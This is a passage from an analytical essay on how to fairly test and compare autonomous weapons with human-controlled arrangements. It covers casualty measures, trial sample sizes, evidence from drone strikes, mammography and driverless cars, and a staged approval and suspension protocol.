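Even perfect records would leave some comparisons undecided. Suppose that, for the same objectives, one arrangement costs an army ten of its own soldiers and kills four civilians, while another costs one soldier and kills eight civilians. Let *w* be the number of soldiers' lives that count for as much as one civilian's. The first arrangement is better if

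10 + 4*w* < 1 + 8*w*, which means *w* > 2.25

Someone who counts every life equally would choose the second arrangement, with nine deaths instead of 14, while someone who thinks soldiers should accept three times the danger to spare civilians would choose the first. Simpson and Müller would also choose the first, because they hold that soldiers may not protect themselves by putting enemy civilians in more danger. Better data could correct the four death tolls, but choosing *w* is a moral judgment. Leaving enemy soldiers out of the sum is also a moral choice, and defenders of the argument from dignity would reject it.

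Rare disasters raise a similar question. Suppose a mixed arrangement kills ten civilians in every campaign, while an autonomous weapon kills none in 99 campaigns out of 100 but 900 in the other, because a software fault affects every copy at once. The weapon does slightly better on average, with nine deaths per campaign. Many people would still prefer the mixed arrangement, because a massacre can wipe out a whole village or widen a war. Others would answer that a child who dies alone loses just as much as one who dies with hundreds of others. The average doesn't show which view is right. Early results could also be misleading, because there is a 90% chance that the weapon would kill nobody in its first ten campaigns.

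### A minimum set of measures

Since people weigh harms differently, assessors should publish them separately. Readers can then apply their own weights, and they can see whether one arrangement does better on everything, in which case the weights don't matter. A reasonable minimum for each control arrangement would be:

| Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|
| Civilians killed and injured | Totals as a range, and rates per attack and per objective |
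| Wrongful engagements | The number of protected people and objects encountered |
| Lawful targets missed | What those targets did afterwards |
| People attacked while surrendering or wounded | The number whose surrender the attackers accepted |
| Own forces killed | Friendly fire listed separately |
| Enemy soldiers killed | Munitions used per objective, and repeat strikes on disabled targets |
| Homes, hospitals and water systems damaged | How many people lost the service, and for how long |
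| People displaced or living in fear | Survey results from before and after the weapon arrived |
| Allegations of harm | How many the army assessed, upheld, compensated and left open |
| Number of attacks and new operations | Any change in the rules on using force |
| Worst single incident | Whether the same fault could recur in other copies |
| Attacks that no person examined individually | Who or what identified each target |

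The last measure matters most to people who hold the principle view. In their view, a lower death toll would not make up for such attacks, but they and their opponents could still use the same table.

Assessors should also state who counted the casualties for each figure, what sources they used and what they assumed about unidentified victims. If security prevents publication, an outside inspector could check the records.

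Separate figures also make it harder for an army to look good by changing what it attacks. If deaths per attack were the only published measure, an army using arrangement A could halve its rate to match B's by adding 100 strikes on empty warehouses. The rate per objective would also fall if the warehouses counted as objectives, but the total would still be 20 deaths.

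## How to compare the arrangements fairly

Even with all these measures, an army could not tell which arrangement was safest if one of them had handled the easy missions. The empirical view therefore depends on comparing the arrangements on the same kind of task. That is probably possible now for a ship's gun that shoots at missiles. It is much harder for a drone that hunts gunmen through a town, where tests can more easily show that a weapon is dangerous than that it is safe.

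### Testing people and software together

Evaluators have to test the whole arrangement: the software and sensors, the operators with their usual training and workload, the radio link, and the rules on when to fire. Suppose program A proposes a wrong target 5% of the time and program B 2%. If A shows its evidence clearly and operators catch 80% of its mistakes, wrong targets that get through make up 1% of its proposals. If operators catch only 20% of B's mistakes, the figure is 1.6%, so evaluators who tested the software alone would choose the wrong program.

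Data from real strikes also suggest that the weapon only partly explains civilian deaths. *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) analysed two public databases of American drone strikes in Pakistan. About two-thirds of strikes killed civilians before 2008, but only 13% or 14% did from 2010 onwards, although all the attacks used remotely piloted drones. Changes in targets or in reporting may explain some of the fall. But Lewis argues that civilian deaths depend less on the choice of aircraft than on the whole process, from training and planning to learning from past mistakes.

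On the human side, evaluators should test the best available alternative.

### From recorded scenes to real attacks

The cheapest test uses **recorded scenes** from past missions in which investigators later established who was there. Testers run each arrangement on the same footage, with the same time limit, and record whether it would attack or hold fire. This measures both wrongful attacks and missed targets over thousands of scenes. But the operators can't move the camera or send a patrol to look, and they know that nobody will die. The right answers must come from evidence other than the army's original judgement, or a man the army wrongly listed as a militant would count as a correct target.

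Some scenes have no obvious right answer even when the facts are clear. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, about a girl herding goats in Afghanistan. She circled a sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her, though a machine might lawfully have done so. Evaluators should decide how to score such a scene before they see the results. The ethical problems of this design are small, mainly the privacy of the people in the footage and the strain on those who watch it.

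**Simulation** adds events that respond to what the operators do. It can measure how an arrangement copes with a queue of targets, a failed radio link or several attacks at once, without putting anyone in danger. However, simulated civilians behave as programmers expect, and a weapon trained in a similar simulator may do well only because the test resembles its training.

Simulation can also show when a decision was right only by luck. Devitt describes a soldier in a tank who is about to fire at a military building when a data feed warns of civilians outside. The enemy has faked the warning, but civilians happen to be walking past, so the soldier is right to hold fire, though only by chance. If evaluators rerun the scene without the civilians, the soldier still believes the fake warning and fails to fire at a lawful target. Evaluators should run many scenes in such pairs, changing one detail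 that ought to change the decision.

In **live exercises**, role-players act as fighters and civilians in front of the real sensors and crew. Heat, dust and tired operators affect the results, and a role-player may surrender clumsily or run in an unplanned direction. But even a large exercise produces only hundreds of encounters, and nobody in it is truly afraid. Organisers would rightly hesitate to include small children, who matter greatly in real attacks. The exercise is ethical if the role-players are adults who volunteer freely and the weapon physically cannot fire at them.

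The next step is **silent running**, in which people conduct a real operation while the machine only records what it would have done. This is a good way to find where the soldiers and the machine disagree, but it is less useful for determining which was right. If soldiers did not fire on a man the machine would have attacked, nobody may ever learn who he was. Silent running also cannot test approval control, because officers who saw the machine's proposals might decide differently, and it cannot show how enemies would respond to a weapon that attacks.

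Running the machine silently adds no danger, but it can create an ethical problem if the machine detects something the crew has missed. If it detects a school seconds before a strike, evaluators should warn the crew, even if that compromises their data, and record that they did.

The most realistic design is a **matched comparison of real attacks**. Analysts pair attacks that used different arrangements but had similar targets, terrain, urgency and intelligence. Investigators then visit the sites to establish what each attack hit. This measures actual harm, but it can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as an officer's habit of giving doubtful cases to the most careful crew.

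Randomly choosing the arrangement for each attack would solve that problem. Doctors do this with treatments when they don't know which is better. But patients can refuse to take part and may benefit from the treatment, whereas civilians near an attack cannot refuse. The duty to take feasible precautions also limits an army's freedom to use an arrangement it thinks is more dangerous. Randomly assigning approving officers one of two screen designs might be defensible, but it would not be defensible to release an autonomous weapon on half the suspected fighters in a town as an experiment.

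### How many trials are enough

Suppose a weapon goes through 300 independent trials without a wrongful engagement. If its true rate of wrongful engagements were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, for *n* clean trials, they solve

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

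Testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistaken attack on a protected person or object to show that the rate of such attacks is below 0.1%. Only trials with a protected person or object present count, because a weapon that encounters only enemy tanks has no opportunity to make this mistake.

A rule that allows no mistakes also rejects some weapons that meet the limit. A weapon with a true wrongful-attack rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% limit, would still have a 26% chance of making at least one wrongful attack in 3,000 trials. Evaluators could allow one mistake and run more trials, but they should choose the rule before testing begins.

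Comparing two arrangements usually takes more trials than checking one of them against a limit. If their true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of engagements needed for each is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the common choices of a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Wrongful rates to tell apart | Engagements needed per arrangement |
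|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | About 200 |
| 2% and 1% | About 2,300 |
| 2% and 1.5% | About 10,800 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | About 23,500 |

Telling a 2% rate of wrongful attacks from a 1% rate takes 2,300 engagements per arrangement, which is manageable in a simulator. In a war, it would mean waiting for about 69 wrongful attacks, 46 under one arrangement and 23 under the other. This is a strong reason to learn as much as possible before the weapons are used in combat.

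These figures assume that the trials are independent. If 300 trials consist of ten runs in each of 30 streets, the runs in one street will tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per street and ρ measures how alike their results are. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and completing them all without a failure shows only that the rate is below about 5%. A manufacturer that advertises a million simulated engagements should therefore state how many different situations they covered.

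### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

Larry Lewis's comparison of drones with crewed aircraft shows how hard real attacks are to interpret. Lewis used classified American data on air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. According to the unclassified summary, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), a drone engagement was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as one by a crewed aircraft. When an attack harmed civilians, drones and crewed aircraft caused about the same number of casualties on average.

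Lewis explained, in a message quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, that a higher rate of harm per attack does not mean drones harmed more civilians in total. Drones accounted for only 5% or 6% of weapon releases in the period. If drones made 60 of 1,000 attacks and harmed civilians in 10% of them, while crewed aircraft made the other 940 and harmed civilians in 1%, drones would have harmed civilians in about six attacks and crewed aircraft in about nine.

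The difference between drones and crewed aircraft doesn't by itself show that a pilot overhead protects civilians better than one at a distant screen. Lewis attributed part of the difference to drone crews' limited training in avoiding civilian harm, which an army can fix without changing the aircraft. The missions may also have differed. A reader of the political science blog Duck of Minerva suggested that crewed aircraft might often have supported troops already in a fight, while drones attacked people whose behaviour looked suspicious.

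An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful attacks in open country | 9 of 900 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Wrongful attacks in towns | 20 of 100 (20%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| All wrongful attacks | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) | 121 of 1,000 (12.1%) |

B is safer in both settings, but its overall rate is four times as high because it gets most of the work in towns. This is confounding, in which another factor, here the setting, affects both which arrangement the army uses and how much harm results. The overall rates alone could not rule out confounding as the explanation for Lewis's result, though the example doesn't show that it is.

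The labels "drone" and "crewed aircraft" can mislead too. In February 2010, helicopters in Uruzgan province killed between 15 and 21 civilians in a convoy that a Predator drone had been tracking. This counts as a crewed strike if strikes are classified by the aircraft that fired, but people watching drone video had helped to identify the target.

Charli Carpenter, who wrote the Duck of Minerva post, thought the finding might well be right, because the Pentagon had little reason to exaggerate civilian casualties. But she pointed out that outsiders could not check the data or the explanation while both remained classified. Another reader replied that some people in the US Air Force had strong reasons to discredit drones. Lewis did not expect the same ratio at other times and places.

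Comparisons between wars are weaker still. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that American drone strikes were about thirty times as likely to kill a civilian as airstrikes by crewed aircraft. Its figures for crewed strikes included the air campaign against Islamic State, for which it averaged estimates from the Pentagon and Airwars. The kind of undercounting that Khan and Gopal found in Iraq might explain much of the difference.

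Comparing the same campaign before and after a rule change avoids some of these problems. In 2013 President Obama required near certainty that no civilian would be harmed in drone strikes outside declared war zones. But the share of strikes in Pakistan that killed civilians had already been falling for years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count part of that earlier decline as an effect of the rule. *Double Standards* (2021) reports that scholars had used the same data to support opposite claims about the policy.

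### Passing a test and then changing

An enemy starts to adapt once a weapon enters service. If fighters learn that it ignores vehicles with an ambulance's roof marking, they will paint the marking on their trucks, and the army may respond by reprogramming the weapon to attack marked vehicles, including real ambulances. Enemies deceive soldiers as well, but a trick that works on one copy of a program will usually work on the others. Evaluators can regularly pay a separate team to look for such tricks before the enemy finds them, though they can't test tricks that nobody has thought of.

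Software updates are a more routine problem, because trials of the old version do not cover the new one. After 3,000 clean trials, a developer may change the program to recognise a new type of truck and accidentally make it worse at recognising buses. Rerunning stored scenes will catch many such faults, but a developer who knows those scenes can tune the program to pass them, so some test scenes should be new and secret. Human units also change when experienced operators leave, and a fair protocol would require them to requalify too.

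Identical copies make rare faults more dangerous. If a fault appears only in conditions that occur in one encounter in 2,000, there is an 86% chance that 300 trials will miss it. A fleet that has 20,000 encounters would meet those conditions about ten times, perhaps all in one foggy week. An army can't see this risk in average results, so engineers have to look for such conditions deliberately. Commanders can also limit how many copies operate at once until the weapon has a longer record.

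Manufacturers want sales, armies want to keep the weapons they have bought, and campaigners may publicise only the failures. Their evidence can still be useful, but testers should publish their measures and pass marks in advance and give all the results, including secret ones, to someone who has nothing to gain from them.

### What doctors and car regulators can do

Breast cancer screening is similar to targeting in that people and software search many images for something rare, and both missed cases and false alarms do harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to different screening arrangements.

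The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes a trial with two groups. In one, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each image and helped them spot cancers. In the other, two radiologists read every image without AI. The trial therefore compared complete arrangements of people and machines. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms.

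The main measure was cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which include those the screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. A difference of that size could be due to chance, and by the formula above, confirming it would take nearly 590,000 women in each group. The researchers set out to answer an easier question, whether the AI arrangement was worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand, and found that it was not.

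Weapons testers could ask the same question, but they would have to state openly how much extra harm they would tolerate. If the true rate of wrongful engagements were 1% under both arrangements, testers would need about 6,200 engagements under each to show that one was no more than half a percentage point worse than the other.

War lacks most of the conditions that made the Swedish trial possible. Fighters can disguise themselves in response to better detection software, which tumours don't do. Missed cancers tend to be found later in both groups, but a person killed by mistake may stay in the records as a fighter. The women exposed to a new method's mistakes could also benefit from its successes, which may not be true of civilians exposed to a weapon's mistakes.

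Driving is a closer comparison because no one randomly assigned journeys to human drivers or driverless cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, the driverless cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, according to the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The comparison covered nearly 50 million driverless miles and more than 220 billion human ones, according to Auto Service World.

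The researchers also had to count the same kinds of crashes for Waymo cars and human drivers. Waymo cars had 736 reported crashes in the period, but only 22% were likely to be serious enough for a police report (AutoGuide, *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*). Comparing all 736 with the human drivers' police-reported crashes would have made the cars look far worse. A weapon that logs every mistake would likewise look worse when compared with soldiers who report only the mistakes they notice.

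The average also hid large differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study left out freeways because the cars did not yet drive on them without a human driver. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. The company says nobody was hurt. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the ban alongside Waymo's own finding that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

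Both can be true, since a good record on city streets is not evidence about how the cars handle roadworks on a freeway. California could withdraw one permission without waiting for a death, while the cars kept running elsewhere. Regulators could do this because the cars drive in public, the company counts their miles, and the state can stop a company that wants to keep operating. No outside regulator has that power over an army. Military use also has no unit comparable to a mile driven, and an enemy, unlike most other drivers, tries to make the system fail.

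### Weapons reviews and the UN's scenarios

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. But each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The test is also whether a weapon can be used lawfully, so a weapon may pass even if another arrangement would harm fewer civilians.

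Engineers' tests fill part of the gap. Firlej and Taeihagh found software checks and realistic trials in the American directive, and reviewers can use the results to judge whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians well enough. Devitt wants reviewers to examine how a person, a machine or a team of both reaches its conclusions, since a run of correct answers may rest on luck or on a source that the enemy can fake.

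The UN's disarmament research institute has published scenarios that could make these tests easier to compare. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes missions on land, at sea and in the air in two fictional wars, one between two states and one between a state and an armed group. Each scenario sets out the mission, the targets and several ways of using an autonomous weapon. Users can then choose a favourable, adverse or uncertain version of conditions such as civilian presence or the reliability of intelligence.

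A government can ask whether an existing weapon could comply with the law in a given scenario, or start from the scenario and work out what sensors and override controls a weapon would need. Persi Paoli and colleagues also ask whether the weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same effect, a question that ordinary legal reviews leave out.

The compendium's scenarios give no legal answers and leave out details of particular weapons, so that each state can add its own. The compendium is therefore good for discussion, but it does not produce error rates. Evaluators could turn the scenarios into scored simulations and exercises, with agreed answers and many variations. They would have to keep some variations secret, because developers could prepare for published ones.

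### A staged protocol

A fair protocol would begin with a written plan that names the mission, the exact version of the arrangement, the alternative it must match, the largest acceptable wrongful rate and the margin for "no worse". It would then move from harmless tests to real attacks:

| Stage | Test | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recorded scenes and simulation | Wrongful rate below the limit with 95% confidence, and no worse than the alternative |
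| 2 | Live exercises, with a team trying to fool the weapon | No wrongful attack in 300 varied encounters, and operators able to stop the weapon whenever the plan says they can |
| 3 | Silent running during real missions | No worse than the people it runs beside, after investigators have checked every disagreement and a random sample of agreements |
| 4 | Real attacks on objects, in one setting where civilians are rare | Ground investigation or equally good evidence for every attack, with harm still within the limits |
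| 5 | One new target type or setting at a time | Stages 1 to 4 repeated for the new use |

Stage 3 includes a random sample because people and machines can make the same mistake. Investigators who looked only at disagreements would miss any case in which both mistook a farmer for a fighter.

The judges should suspend every copy of the weapon if any of these things happens:

- A wrongful attack has a cause that other copies could share, or one that nobody can find.
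- The accumulated record no longer shows that the arrangement is as safe as the alternative.
- Someone changes the software that recognises targets, or the enemy finds a way to fool it.
- Civilians move into an area that the tests treated as nearly empty.
- The army withholds records or keeps investigators away from a site.

Suspending a whole fleet after one bad attack can be fair, even if it seems harsher than the treatment of human crews, because one crew's mistake does not usually mean that every other crew will repeat it. Suspension can lead to more deaths if the replacement is worse, so investigators should work quickly, and the army should keep enough trained people to take over. Permission should in any case lapse after a fixed period unless the judges renew it.

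Lewis's experience in Afghanistan suggests that those judges should be independent of the manufacturer, the unit that uses the weapon and the officials who bought it. Between 2006 and 2009, American forces investigated each case of civilian harm, changed their guidance and promised that it would not happen again, but similar cases continued. Lewis says the cycle ended only when outsiders studied all the potential cases over several years. The judges also need security clearance, their own investigators, access to outside casualty records and the legal power to suspend a weapon. They should report publicly to the legislature, leaving out technical weaknesses. A government at war could still overrule them, but it would have to do so openly.

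The frigate's gun could probably complete stage 4, because its targets are easy to recognise and the crew can fire at target drones in exercises. The drone that hunts riflemen would probably stall at stage 3, where investigators would have to find out who hundreds of living people in a war zone were. Stage 4 would also exclude it, because that stage allows attacks only on objects. It could attack people only if the judges approved them as a new target type in stage 5. A supporter of the empirical view should accept this delay, since the case for the drone depends on evidence that does not yet exist.

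### What the principle view would answer

Someone who holds the principle view would say that the protocol measures harm but doesn't show, even after three thousand clean trials, that anyone decided to kill the particular person who dies. They would refuse to let a weapon that targets people enter stage 4 or 5, whatever its results. Some would also object to silent running, because a machine would already be sorting living people into targets and non-targets, which Stop Killer Robots considers dehumanising in itself. And they might fear that an army that had spent years testing a weapon would find it hard to accept "no" at the end.

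They could still use much of the protocol to find out whether an officer who approves strikes really examines them, and to test weapons that attack only objects or software that warns a crew about civilians.

A clear result in the machine's favour would be the hardest for supporters of human control to answer, because their rule would then lead to more deaths. They could reply that the machine should warn soldiers about civilians and leave the decision to the soldiers. That would be a good answer if tests of this new arrangement showed that soldiers heeded the warnings.
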